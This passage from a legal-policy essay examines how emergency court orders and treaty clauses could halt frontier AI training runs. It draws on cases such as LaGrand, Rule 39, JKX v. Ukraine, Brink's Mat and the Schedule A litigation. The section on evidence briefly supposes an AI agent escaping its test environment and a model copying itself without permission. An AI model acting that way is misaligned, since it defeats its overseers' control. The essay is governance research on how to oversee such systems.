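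The threatened penalty of €100,000 a day would hardly deter a state with a large AI program. Computing in the worked case costs $7.2 million a day, so the penalty would add less than 2 percent to that cost.

The court's treatment of scientific uncertainty is more promising for an applicant. The experts disagreed about the logging, and the court found the case urgent because no available information ruled out irreversible damage beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, requires an applicant to show that irreparable harm is likely. But the European judges relied on the precautionary principle, which the EU treaties prescribe for environmental policy. An AI agreement would need a similar principle for judges to halt work because of a danger that nobody can yet measure.

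### Requests from individuals and investors

The ICJ hears only states, but the European Court of Human Rights also hears individuals who say that one of the Council of Europe's 46 member states has violated their rights. Under Rule 39 of its Rules of Court, it can order interim measures when a right protected by the European Convention on Human Rights is at imminent risk of irreparable harm.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Requests for interim measures* describes the procedure, which is entirely in writing. Five senior judges act as duty judges, and in practice none of them handles a request against their own country. If there is time, a judge can question the government before deciding. If not, the judge can order a measure for a limited period, collect information from both sides, and then extend or lift it. Nobody can appeal the decision, but a government that has new information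 or thinks the measure is no longer necessary can ask the court to reconsider at any time. The court warns that it may be unable to deal with a request in a deportation case if the request arrives less than one working day before the scheduled removal.

The European Convention doesn't mention interim measures, but the court has held since *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* in 2005 that they are binding. It reasons that states have promised to let people bring cases effectively, and that a state breaks this promise if it causes irreparable harm before the court can rule. *Rule 39 and the Rule of Law*, from the British think tank Policy Exchange, disputes this. In the foreword, Lord Sumption, a former UK Supreme Court judge, describes Rule 39 as a power to "recommend" measures. British criticism grew after the court stopped the removal of asylum seekers to Rwanda in 2022. One of the reforms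 that followed ended the anonymity of the judges who make these orders, as EIN's *Changes follow criticism from UK in wake of 2022 interim measures* reports.

Most requests to the European Court of Human Rights for interim measures fail. The court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026) counts 2,701 decisions. The court granted 222 requests, dismissed 495, and found that the other 1,984 fell outside the rule on interim measures. Of the 222 granted requests, 187 concerned borders, expulsion or extradition, according to the court's *Interim measures accepted*. The court sometimes grants requests on other subjects. In May 2026 it ordered an interim measure in a dispute about judges of Poland's Constitutional Court, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2026).

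An applicant who feared a new AI model would probably fail too. The court usually requires "a clearly arguable case of a genuine threat to life and limb", and it would be hard to show that a training run poses such a threat imminently to a particular person. The court also could not act against the United States or China, which have not joined the European Convention. Its procedure is still worth copying for AI, because a duty judge can stop something for a few days and hear the government in that time.

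Many investment treaties also let foreign investors take a government to arbitration. The SCC Arbitration Institute's *Emergency Arbitrators Decisions in Investment Treaty Disputes at the SCC* (2024) counts 61 bilateral treaties that apply the SCC's rules. In April 2014 the company TSIKInvest obtained the first publicly known emergency decision under an investment treaty. The decision required Moldova to suspend measures that would have deprived investors of their shareholdings in local banks, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Emergency Relief in Investment Arbitration* (2026).

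*JKX v. Ukraine* shows that a state may go unheard even after it receives notice. JKX, a gas producer, objected when Ukraine raised its gas royalties. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *JKX vs. Ukraine* (2016) says that the parties learned of the emergency arbitrator's appointment on 8 January 2015. On 14 January he ordered Ukraine not to collect royalties above the previous rate of 28 percent. Ukraine's justice ministry had confirmed receiving the notice but took no part. *Enforcement of emergency arbitration awards*, by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, explains that the ministry could not process the papers properly in time because of the New Year holiday.

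Ukraine's courts then disagreed about whether those six days had been enough. The first judge found that Ukraine had received proper notice, according to the arbitration lawyer William Kirtley. A Kyiv appeal court disagreed and refused to enforce the order, citing both the notice and public policy (Asters' *Ukrainian Supreme Court ends saga over enforcement of SCC emergency arbitrator award*). In February 2016 a higher court sent the case back. It found that the appeal court had not considered the facts properly or justified its point about public policy, according to Moise (2016), *JKX Oil & Gas and others v. Ukraine*. The emergency decision had taken less than a week, but the companies were still litigating two years later, in January 2017.

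The six days were probably fair for a government with a justice ministry and a simple question to answer, but they fell at a very bad time of year. The applicant gained little from the speed, since Ukraine used the argument about notice to help delay enforcement for years. A state with 72 hours left in a training run would need to delay enforcement only that long to finish it.

### What each order depended on

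| Case | Why the tribunal had power | What it stopped | What the state could do before the order | How it was heard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand, ICJ | Protocol to the Vienna Convention | One execution | Object at a meeting that morning | No hearing before the execution |
| Białowieża, EU court | EU treaties | Logging in listed parts of one forest | It had not yet replied | In writing after 8 days, in person after 46 |
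| Rule 39, Strasbourg | European Convention on Human Rights | Usually one removal from a country | Sometimes answer written questions | In writing |
| JKX, emergency arbitrator | Energy Charter Treaty, on energy investment | Royalties above 28 percent | Take part in the case for six days | It declined to take part, then contested enforcement |

All four tribunals relied on consent that the state had given long before the emergency. That consent can cover more than the state expected, because many governments signed investment treaties before the SCC introduced emergency arbitrators. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Jurisdiction of Emergency Arbitrator in Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2019) says that these arbitrators have required only that they appear at first sight to have jurisdiction. When a company called Evrobalt requested emergency relief, the arbitrator relied partly on Moldova's earlier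 failure to deny that the company was an investor. The ICJ used a similar first-sight test in LaGrand. But a tribunal still needs an agreement that appears to give it jurisdiction, and no country has signed one about AI red lines.

Each order also named something that officials could recognize and stop. Arizona's governor, for example, knew which execution the ICJ meant. An order not to develop dangerous AI would be far less useful than one naming a data centre and a training run, because a state could always deny that its work was dangerous.

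The later hearing is the weakest point. Only the Białowieża case had a conventional one, and it came after 46 days, a very long time to leave a training run idle. In LaGrand, the execution made a later hearing pointless. If the ICJ had been as slow as the EU court, it would have acted several days after Walter LaGrand's death. In the worked case, a court as fast as the ICJ would act with about 48 hours of the run left, while one that took seven days would act four days after the run ended.

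### What the draft AI agreements would allow

The Council of Europe's AI convention provides no urgent way to halt a state's AI work. It directs governments to settle their disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. Proposals for limiting frontier AI are more ambitious, but they rely mainly on monitoring and pressure from other governments.

The most detailed proposal is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need the coalition's approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. An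 executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

Under this draft, the government of the country where a run takes place should be the first authority to stop it. In Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". If a government fails to act, the others can impose sanctions and visa bans, and can disrupt the development "if needed". Their evidence would come from intelligence agencies, inspections, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and checks on how chips are used.

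Article I also commits the parties to a dispute process "to minimize unnecessary Protective Actions". This implies that an accused state should normally have a chance to explain itself before other states act. But a government that believes its rival is hours from a dangerous breakthrough may act on its own judgment of the evidence without waiting for an explanation. An independent judge with the power to order a short halt to the work could make such action less likely.

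In the worked case, such a judge would have only hours to act. If each of the run's 100,000 accelerators performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the run reaches 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about seven hours. A court that took as long as the ICJ did in LaGrand could not stop the developer from crossing that threshold. Scher and colleagues therefore sensibly concentrate on finding the chips and monitoring them before a run starts. A court order would mainly help to end a violation already under way or to keep the resulting weights from spreading.

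*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes two kinds of enforcement in the wider literature. The first resembles the enforcement of existing treaties, through sanctions or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can call for provisional measures, but the United States and China could each veto a resolution against itself. The second is technical. Signatories would hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key.

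The keys would stop work faster than any court could. But unless the agreement added safeguards, one government could halt another's AI work without showing any evidence, and the accused government would have to argue afterwards to get its key back. This would amount to an order made without notice, with the applicant also acting as judge. Finke doesn't count on the technology being ready, and assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

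### A model clause

A clause for urgent orders could combine the Strasbourg court's duty judges with a much earlier hearing than Poland got. It could read:

> Any party, or the head of the inspection body, may ask the duty judge for an order against another party. The applicant must name the site and the training run, supply a signed statement from a person with direct knowledge and a measurement from a separate source, and disclose any facts it knows that weaken its case. The judge may order the accused party to ensure that (a) nobody moves the run's weights off the site, releases them or uses them; (b) nobody deletes the run's records; or (c) the run does not start, or pauses once the operator has saved a checkpoint. The judge may make an order under (a) or (b) without warning, but must give the accused party four hours to reply before making one under (c). An order expires 72 hours after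 the accused party's contact point receives it. The judge must hear that party within 48 hours of receipt, and may extend the order only after the hearing. Orders are binding, and each party must give a national authority the legal power to carry them out immediately. This article continues to bind a party for four months after it gives notice of withdrawal.

*Who may apply.* The inspection body can apply for an order, as states can, because states often hesitate to accuse a powerful partner. The European Commission did much the same against Poland. Private individuals can't apply, because a duty judge who received thousands of requests a year, as the European Court of Human Rights does, might miss the urgent one. But an engineer who knows about an unlawful run could take the evidence to the inspectors. The parties should appoint several duty judges in advance and keep them on call, and no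 judge should handle a case involving their own country. The executive council should not make these decisions, since its members are the states most likely to be accused.

An insider's account and electricity readings are much more convincing together than separately. The insider may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and the readings alone may not distinguish training from other heavy use of the chips. The applicant in the worked case has both kinds of evidence, so it could apply under this clause if it were a party to the agreement. The drafters would also need to say how sure the judge must be.

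Every act on the list concerns one training run at one site. As in arbitration, warning the government could defeat an order about weights or records, but it would not make the run finish any sooner. The judge therefore has to contact the government beforehand only when ordering the run itself to stop. In the worked case, four more hours of training would cost the developer $1.2 million in computing.

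A 72-hour pause would cost that developer $21.6 million, while a pause of 46 days, the time Poland waited for a hearing, would cost about $331 million. Holding the hearing within 48 hours leaves the judge at least a day to decide whether to extend the order before the 72 hours end. The clock starts when the contact point receives the order, so each government has to staff that office on weekends and holidays. A government could not then argue, as Ukraine's defenders did, that the papers arrived when nobody could deal with them.

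Paragraph 6 states that orders are binding, which the ICJ and the Strasbourg court had to work out from texts that were unclear or silent. It also rules out the excuse that a government has no power over a private company or a regional governor. The four-month notice period for withdrawal comes from Finke, who recommends it because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A state that receives an order could still announce its withdrawal, but it would remain bound until long after the 72 hours had passed. If the parties also held keys to one another's infrastructure, they could agree to withhold a key only while a duty judge's order to pause is in force.

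## Proving the case on one side's evidence

A judge who has to decide within hours whether to stop a training run relies mostly on written evidence. Nobody has cross-examined the witnesses, and if the developer has had no notice, nobody has pointed out what the evidence omits. Sometimes the evidence isn't even in writing yet. In December 1986 an English judge froze the assets of nine people and companies based on a barrister's account of what the police had told the barrister's client, with a promise that a solicitor would put it in a sworn statement. A US federal judge could not have done that, because Rule 65 requires sworn facts before a judge can issue an order without notice.

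### What each kind of evidence can show

The best witness is usually someone who works on the training run. An engineer can swear to which model the chips are training, when the run will end and what managers said about the limit. The sworn statement should separate what the engineer saw from what colleagues said. It should also give numbers, because a judge can quickly check a calculation but can do very little with a claim that the model is "enormous". A standard approximation is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. If the engineer saw settings for 2 trillion weights and 26 trillion tokens, the full run will use about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

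Electricity readings can also yield a similar figure. Suppose the agreed limit in the worked case is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the run lasts 90 days, and each of the 100,000 accelerators performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together they perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations over the run and pass the limit on day 29. A site of that size might draw around 140 megawatts, cooling included, and readings from the local grid could show whether it has drawn that much continuously.

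The developer might instead be using the chips to answer customers' questions or train several smaller models. Customer demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while training is steadier, but this difference offers only a hint. The calculation is still useful because it leaves a lot of room for innocent explanations and shows that the developer would be under the limit only if it were using less than about a third of the chips on this run.

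Network data are more relevant when the applicant fears that someone will copy the weights. At two bytes each, 2 trillion weights take up 4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under an hour. A sudden transfer of that size looks suspicious, but encryption hides its contents. By the time the applicant has noticed the transfer and found a judge, it has probably finished.

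The developer's training logs would settle most of these questions, since they record the number of chips, the steps completed and the time of each checkpoint. An outsider will rarely have them. An insider may have screenshots, but those are easy to fake and may leave out the page that explains the rest. A cloud company's bills are harder to dispute. They show how many chips the developer rented and for how long, but not why. The cloud company also probably owes the developer confidentiality.

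An applicant trying to prove a breach of a red line about capabilities, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission, will want a report from an outside evaluator. That report would be nearly useless for proving a breach of a limit on computation. Even as evidence of capabilities, it describes only one version of a model under test conditions, and the developer will say that it has since fixed the problem or added safeguards. The applicant can answer that a bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model that copied itself in a test can do so, while a clean result may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt.

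A developer can hardly deny its own incident report, so an admission that an agent escaped its test environment is strong evidence that it did. But the report describes a past event and usually explains the repair, while the judge has to predict what will happen in the next few days. And if courts too readily use candid reports to shut developers down, developers will publish fewer of them.

An applicant without access to the developer's systems needs only enough evidence of a breach to justify a short order, which can require the developer to keep the logs that would prove the rest. In the worked case, the engineer's two numbers and the electricity readings both indicate about three times the limit, and an error in one would not explain the other. Unless the applicant insists on secrecy, it can then telephone the developer, ask how much computation the run has used, and put the answer in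 its sworn statement. A company under the limit can reply in one sentence. A refusal doesn't prove a breach, since lawyers often advise clients to say nothing, but a judge can reasonably weigh it with the other evidence.

### Full and frank disclosure

When the respondent is absent, the applicant must also present the case against its own application. The leading English statement of this duty is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe* (1988). Robbers had stolen gold worth about £25 million from the security company Brink's Mat at Heathrow Airport in 1983. The company traced some of the money to property deals, and in December 1986 it obtained an order covering the proceeds of a dockland site in London, which Stephen Kay and his Panamanian company claimed. Kay was a close friend of Relton, a solicitor who had admitted knowing that stolen gold had paid for other deals.

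Brink's Mat did not tell the first judge that Kay had been open with its loss adjusters (investigators of insurance claims) about his dealings with Relton. His openness could suggest he didn't know about the stolen money. It was also relevant to whether the judge should act without warning him.

Lord Justice Ralph Gibson set out seven principles, which amount to the following:

- The applicant must disclose all the material facts, fully and fairly.
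- A fact is material if the judge needs it to decide the application, and the court decides this, not the applicant or its lawyers.
- The applicant must make proper inquiries first, so the duty covers facts it would have discovered by making them.
- How much inquiry is proper depends on the case, the probable effect of the order on the respondent, and the time available.
- A court will take away any advantage that the applicant gained by breaching the duty.
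- Whether the court ends the order at once depends on how important the missing fact was. An innocent mistake counts in the applicant's favor but doesn't settle the matter.
- The court may still continue the order, or make a new one, despite the breach.

Brink's Mat benefited from the last of these. One judge had lifted the order, partly because of the non-disclosure, but the Court of Appeal restored it, holding that the company had breached the duty innocently and that the first judge would have made the same order immediately if he had known everything. Lord Justice Slade described the rule as "essentially penal" and thought that ending the order would be out of all proportion to the offence. He also suspected that some respondents were seizing on small omissions because they had little else to argue.

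The fourth principle would be demanding for an applicant against an AI developer. The applicant would need to inquire carefully before seeking an order that costs the developer $7.2 million a day. Lack of time can excuse some gaps, but not for an applicant who has known about the run for two months.

English judges can be less forgiving than the Court of Appeal was in 1987. In *Derma Med Limited & Anor v Dr Zack Ally & Ors*, the claimants obtained an order without notice in June 2023 to enforce a doctor's promises about competition and confidentiality. The first judge thought they had a strong case and that the doctor would probably cover his tracks if warned. In October another judge ended the order because of significant failures of disclosure and refused to grant a new one. Farrer & Co's *Full and frank disclosure* concludes from three 2025 cases that courts are becoming less tolerant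 of such failures but remain flexible about minor procedural errors. According to 3PB's *Application for a without notice injunction*, a strong case on the merits is never a good reason for failing to disclose.

A court quoted in RPC's *Full and frank disclosure means more than just putting relevant matters* said that the applicant must draw the judge's attention to the most important weaknesses in its evidence and law. Burying an awkward document in a large file doesn't meet this duty. In a case described by Harneys, the claimant had raised only a few procedural points on the absent defendants' behalf. The judge wanted the claimant to present the arguments the defendants could be expected to make against the "key building blocks" of the claim.

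American lawyers have a similar duty in most states, under professional rules based on the American Bar Association's model. A lawyer who goes before a judge without the other side present must disclose all the material facts the lawyer knows, including facts that hurt the client's case. The English duty goes further because it also covers facts the applicant should have found out.

In the worked case, an honest applicant would have to tell the judge at least this:

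- The estimate from the electricity readings fails if less than a third of the chips are working on this run.
- The engineer may have a grievance, and heard some of the facts from colleagues.
- The contract may not count abandoned runs, experiments or fine-tuning toward the limit, in which case the total could be lower.
- On the applicant's own figures, the run passed the limit about two months ago, so the applicant may have waited too long.
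- The last three days add only about 3 percent to the computation, so a pause may achieve little.
- A pause costs the developer $7.2 million a day and may also affect its customers.
- The developer has lawyers who answer the telephone, and may have answered earlier questions openly, as Kay did.
- The applicant may gain from a delay, for example if it competes with the developer or wants to renegotiate the contract.
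- A cheaper order, such as one to keep the weights where they are, might protect the applicant just as well.

A judge who has read this list may well refuse to pause the run. The disclosures do much less to weaken a request to preserve the logs, since hardly any of them is a reason to let the developer delete its records.

### Posner's formula

Judges seldom put a number on how likely an applicant must be to win. Judge Richard Posner proposed a way of doing so for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Chicago. As Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, explained, a judge acting in haste will sometimes be wrong and should choose the course that makes mistakes cheapest. The judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if

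P × H<sub>a</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>r</sub>

where P is the probability that the applicant will win at trial, H<sub>a</sub> is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge refuses the order, and H<sub>r</sub> is the irreparable harm to the respondent if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing and the right side the expected cost of wrongly granting. Rearranged, the formula says that P must exceed H<sub>r</sub> ÷ (H<sub>a</sub> + H<sub>r</sub>).

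A two-day halt in the worked case costs the developer $14.4 million. The table shows how likely the applicant must be to win, depending on the harm the halt would avoid.

| Harm avoided by the halt | Chance of winning must exceed |
|---|---|
| $14.4 million | 50 percent |
| $50 million | 22 percent |
| $1 billion | 1.4 percent |
| $100 billion | 1 in 6,900 |
| $600 trillion | 1 in 42 million |

The last figure comes from Posner, who conservatively valued human extinction at $600 trillion in a later book about catastrophes. An applicant who could persuade a judge that extinction was at stake would therefore need almost no evidence that the developer had broken its promise.

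Even the 1.4 percent in the middle of the table is troubling. If judges halted every run for which the applicant had that chance of winning, they would wrongly halt about 69 developers for each one they halted rightly. Under the formula, these orders break even, because 69 wrongful halts cost about $1 billion, the same as the harm avoided. But that result depends entirely on the applicant's $1 billion estimate of the harm. The developer could invent large numbers too, perhaps by saying that its model will help to cure a disease and that thousands of people will die for each day of delay.

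Some of the inflation comes from misreading the formula. P is the chance of winning the lawsuit, not the chance of a disaster. If a model has one chance in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion of harm, the harm to enter is $1 billion, and the applicant should have to defend both the odds and the $1 trillion. The harm must also be something the halt would avoid. A two-day pause avoids very little if the developer finishes the dangerous model two days later, unless a judge uses the pause to hear the case.

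The developer's side of the formula can also be smaller than it looks, because Posner counted only irreparable harm. If the applicant provides reliable security for $14.4 million, only the harm that money can't repair still counts, such as a lost lead over a competitor, and the required P falls further.

A minimum showing on the merits prevents most of this. The judge first asks whether the applicant has a reasonable case that the developer broke a binding limit, and compares the harms only if it does. Suppose the judge requires at least a 25 percent chance of winning. Under the formula, that chance is enough to justify a halt that costs $14.4 million once the harm avoided exceeds $43.2 million. Claiming a harm larger than that gains the applicant nothing, so it has to improve its evidence of the breach instead.

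Posner said that his formula was a compact version of the familiar test, which already asks how likely the applicant is to win, and not a new legal standard. His colleague Luther Swygert dissented, insisting that an applicant must show "some likelihood of success on the merits". He pointed out that Posner had never put numbers into the formula, and asked who could say exactly how probable it was that an injunction was a mistake. Judge Will, concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, noted that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards.

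Posner's case also suggests caution about the respondent's losses. A small manufacturer of surgical staplers had tried to drop its distributor, which had billions of dollars in sales. The trial judge issued a TRO on 19 June 1985. The manufacturer then dismissed its employees, and a receiver took over on 25 June. A preliminary injunction followed on 8 July, and the manufacturer filed for bankruptcy about two months later. Posner doubted that the injunction had caused the bankruptcy, while Swygert thought it might have helped to destroy the manufacturer. A large AI developer would survive two idle days, but a small one might not if it needed the finished model to raise its next round of funding.

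The formula is most useful for checking the judge's reasoning. A judge who finds that a halt makes sense only if the harm exceeds $10 billion should ask where that number came from.

### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. They feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or set off one of two other chain reactions with a similar result. If the size of the alleged harm were enough to justify a halt, they should have won. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, had an annual budget of about $900 million. If a year's delay cost that much and a disaster cost Posner's $600 trillion, the formula would favor a halt as long as the chance of winning the case, multiplied by the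 chance of disaster without a halt, exceeded about one in 670,000.

The court did not decide that question. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (Gillmor, 2008), the plaintiffs relied on a US statute that requires an environmental impact statement for "major Federal actions". The United States had paid $531 million toward the collider, less than a tenth of its cost, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. The judge held that this was not a major federal action and dismissed the case on 26 September for lack of jurisdiction. At the hearing, the plaintiffs disputed how much control the United States had, but they offered no substantial written evidence against the officials' sworn declarations. An applicant who disagrees with a developer about who controls a data centre could lose for the same reason.

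The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner lacked standing. According to the ruling reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm did not count as an injury. He had also never properly served CERN with the papers, so no order would have affected the collider.

Eric Johnson, a law professor, thought courts should be able to judge such claims on their merits (*The Black Hole Case*, 2009). He did not want the collider stopped and considered a disaster very unlikely. But he worried that if judges always found procedural grounds to avoid such cases, no court could review a scientific community's decision to take a risk on everyone's behalf. He named artificial intelligence as one possible subject of future cases.

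Johnson first showed why a judge's usual methods fail. A judge can see that the destruction of the Earth outweighs a delay in physics, but can't tell whether the physics raises a serious question. The hearing may also come only ten days after the defendant learns of the case. Expert witnesses don't solve the problem, because nearly every particle physicist's career depends on colliders, and the critics fear for their lives. Calculating the expected gain or loss doesn't solve it either. Posner's book had estimated that an earlier American collider would bring a net loss of $100 million once the risk of extinction was included. Johnson changed two of the assumptions to equally plausible ones and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

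He also found an older precedent that helps an applicant more than *Winter*, where the Supreme Court required likely harm. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), a railway wanted to stop a coal mine from removing the pillars that held up a mountainside. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The Sixth Circuit reversed, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But the trial judge had heard experts from both sides and found that the ground would probably slip. An applicant seeking to halt an AI developer's work would usually have less evidence than that.

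Johnson's alternative is for the judge to assess how likely the scientists are to be wrong, without trying to settle the science. He proposed four lines of inquiry:

- whether the theory behind the safety assurance is new or changing quickly;
- whether the work might contain ordinary mistakes, such as bad data or faulty software;
- whether groupthink or wishful thinking might have led honest people astray;
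- whether the people giving the assurance have something to gain from it.

The collider did poorly on several of these. In 1999 physicists said that such machines would be too weak to make black holes. When new theories suggested otherwise, CERN argued that the black holes would evaporate. After a respected physicist questioned the evaporation, CERN switched to an argument based on observations of eight stars. Every major safety paper had at least one author with ties to the laboratories. One paper about the earlier American collider described a 1-in-5,000 upper limit on the risk of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

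Johnson borrowed part of the reasoning from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When an expert puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the expert's figure.

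This would be a sensible way to read an AI developer's safety report. A judge who knows no machine learning can ask who wrote it, whether the company overruled its own staff, and how often it has withdrawn earlier assurances. But the method works badly in an emergency, because Johnson expected the judge to compel documents, question witnesses and hear both sides, which takes weeks. It also helps the judge decide whether to trust the company's reassurance more than it shows how dangerous the model is. Most people who understand a frontier model well work for a developer or used to, so an applicant could raise the same doubts about nearly every model. A judge who treated those doubts as sufficient would have to halt all of those models.

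An agreed red line removes part of the difficulty. Sancho and Wagner had no such limit, so they had to argue about the physics. The applicant in the worked case can prove a breach by counting operations, without persuading the judge that the model is dangerous. The applicant must still show irreparable harm, and the judge then faces Johnson's problem again, unless crossing the limit is enough under the agreement to justify a short halt.

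### When one-sided hearings become routine

Nobody knows how judges would behave if applications to halt AI work became common, but thousands of trademark cases suggest what could go wrong. In these cases, a brand owner sues dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, many of them in China, and lists their names in a sealed document called Schedule A. It asks for a temporary restraining order without notice to the sellers, and the online marketplace then freezes their accounts. According to the Daily Journal's *Legal scholars urge Federal Circuit to curb SAD IP litigation tactics*, sellers often learn of the case only when their accounts are frozen. Many settle quickly to get their money back, so appeals courts rarely see the cases.

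The law professor Eric Goldman calls this the "SAD Scheme", for "Schedule A Defendants". In *The “SAD” Scheme*, he estimated that by 7 June 2025 brand owners and other rights holders had filed 7,700 such cases against more than 1.5 million defendants, an average of nearly 200 per case, and that 88 percent of the cases were in the Chicago area. *Understanding Schedule A Trademark Litigation*, a guide by the law firm Taft for people who file these cases, found about 4,207 in the federal court there between 2013 and February 2025, but it counted only cases with a particular phrase in the defendants' name.

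Goldman is a committed opponent of the practice, but Knobbe Martens, another law firm, notes that some people consider it essential against foreign counterfeiters. Their argument has some merit, because a seller who is warned can empty an account in minutes. The Second Circuit accepted the same argument from Vuitton, but Vuitton had evidence of how such sellers behaved and asked for an order against only one seller.

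Goldman (2023) argued in *A SAD Scheme of Abusive Intellectual Property Litigation* that judges' deference lets rights owners extract settlements without meeting basic requirements, such as delivering the complaint to the defendants and showing that the court has power over them. Mistakes are discovered mainly when a seller contests the case. In a New York case decided in January 2024, two sellers won less than $20,000 from the applicant's security, and, by Goldman's account, the court did not ask what had happened to the other defendants. Chicago IP Litigation reports that in July 2025 a Chicago judge permanently dismissed a plaintiff's design-patent claims as a penalty for a pattern of misrepresentations, after a seller called Forious asked for sanctions.

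Two weeks later another Chicago judge, John Kness, rejected the practice itself. In *Eicher Motors Limited v. The Partnerships and Unincorporated Associations*, Kness (2025) refused to grant the owner of the Royal Enfield motorcycle brand the usual secret order, calling the case one of thousands brought on the same model. He found that complaints in such cases are usually too general to supply the "specific facts" about each defendant that Rule 65 requires, according to Chicago IP Litigation's *Routine Granting of Preliminary Injunctive Relief in Schedule A Doe Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rejects Common 'Schedule A' Practices in Counterfeit Case* (2025) reported his view that the practice "unreasonably contorted" the court's rules and the defendants' rights in the plaintiffs' favor.

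Kness accepted that counterfeiting does real damage and is hard to fight with the legal tools available. But he called the Schedule A practice "a bridge too far" and put all such cases before him on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *IP Lawsuits With Hundreds of Defendants Demand Detailed Filings*. Crouch (2025), in *After “Schedule A”*, considered the opinion the most thorough any judge had written on the subject. The opinion doesn't bind the other judges on his court, and the law firm Miller Johnson (2025) advised clients that it makes the practice harder in Chicago but doesn't end it nationwide.

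An application against several AI developers could easily repeat the defect that Kness identified, even though a developer has far more money and better lawyers than a seller of phone cases and would complain loudly about a wrongful order. Suppose a campaign group sued six companies and supported its request with one expert's statement about the dangers of frontier models. The statement might be correct and still contain no evidence that any particular company had crossed a limit. The judge should require separate evidence against each company and refuse the order against any company for which there is none.

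## Writing the order: what must stop, and who pays if it was wrong

A judge who accepts the applicant's evidence must still specify what the developer has to stop. Rule 65(d) of the US federal rules, as printed by the University of Iowa, requires every restraining order to give its reasons, state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the developer must or must not do. The order itself must contain that description, so the judge can't just refer to the complaint.

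The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in 1967. A federal judge in Philadelphia had ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award and then held it in contempt. The Court reversed because nobody could tell from the order what the union had to do. An order telling an AI developer to respect its safety agreement would have the same defect.

Good orders name things that people can recognize. In 2026, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the US government in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The order stopped agencies from "implementing, applying, or enforcing in any manner" a presidential directive of 27 February that had told them to stop using the company's technology, so officials could see at once which instruction to ignore. The FTC (2014), the US consumer-protection agency, obtained a sealed order without notice in a case about products meant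 to generate Bitcoins. That order barred false claims about how many Bitcoins the products would generate and when customers would receive their purchases, which is much clearer than a ban on misleading people.

Rule 65(d) also limits whom the order can bind. Besides the parties, it covers their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them. The applicant should send a copy to the developer's cloud company, because a company that receives one and knowingly keeps the forbidden run going is arguably helping the developer to disobey.

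### Five kinds of halt

The table lists five halts, from least to most intrusive. The times are rough estimates and assume that engineers are at work and willing to obey.

| What the developer must not do | Time needed to comply | Can the developer reverse it later? | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | Minutes, to cancel the upload and lock the files | Yes, by releasing them | People waiting to use the model |
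| Start a new run | Minutes, to remove the job from the queue | Yes, and the chips can do other work meanwhile | Hardly anyone |
| Continue a run, after saving a checkpoint | Under an hour | Yes, with some lost time | Customers waiting for the new model |
| Use the model inside the company | Hours or days | Mostly, but some interrupted work may be lost | Safety researchers and outside testers |
| Offer the model to the public | Minutes or hours | Yes, but customers can't get the lost time back | Everyone who relies on the service |

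Saving a checkpoint takes longer than the size of the finished model suggests, because engineers need both the weights and the running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. At about 14 bytes per weight, the checkpoint for the 2-trillion-weight model in the worked case takes up 28 terabytes. A storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second would save it in just under five minutes. The rest of the hour is for reaching the right people and convincing them that the order is genuine, since anyone could telephone a data centre and claim to have a court order.

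A ban on internal use takes much longer to carry out because engineers have to find every agent, test and scheduled job that runs the model. It could also make the company less safe. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it expected models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A judge who bans all internal use without an exception for monitoring may shut down those defences.

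A judge should start at the top of the table and go down only as far as the evidence of harm requires.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

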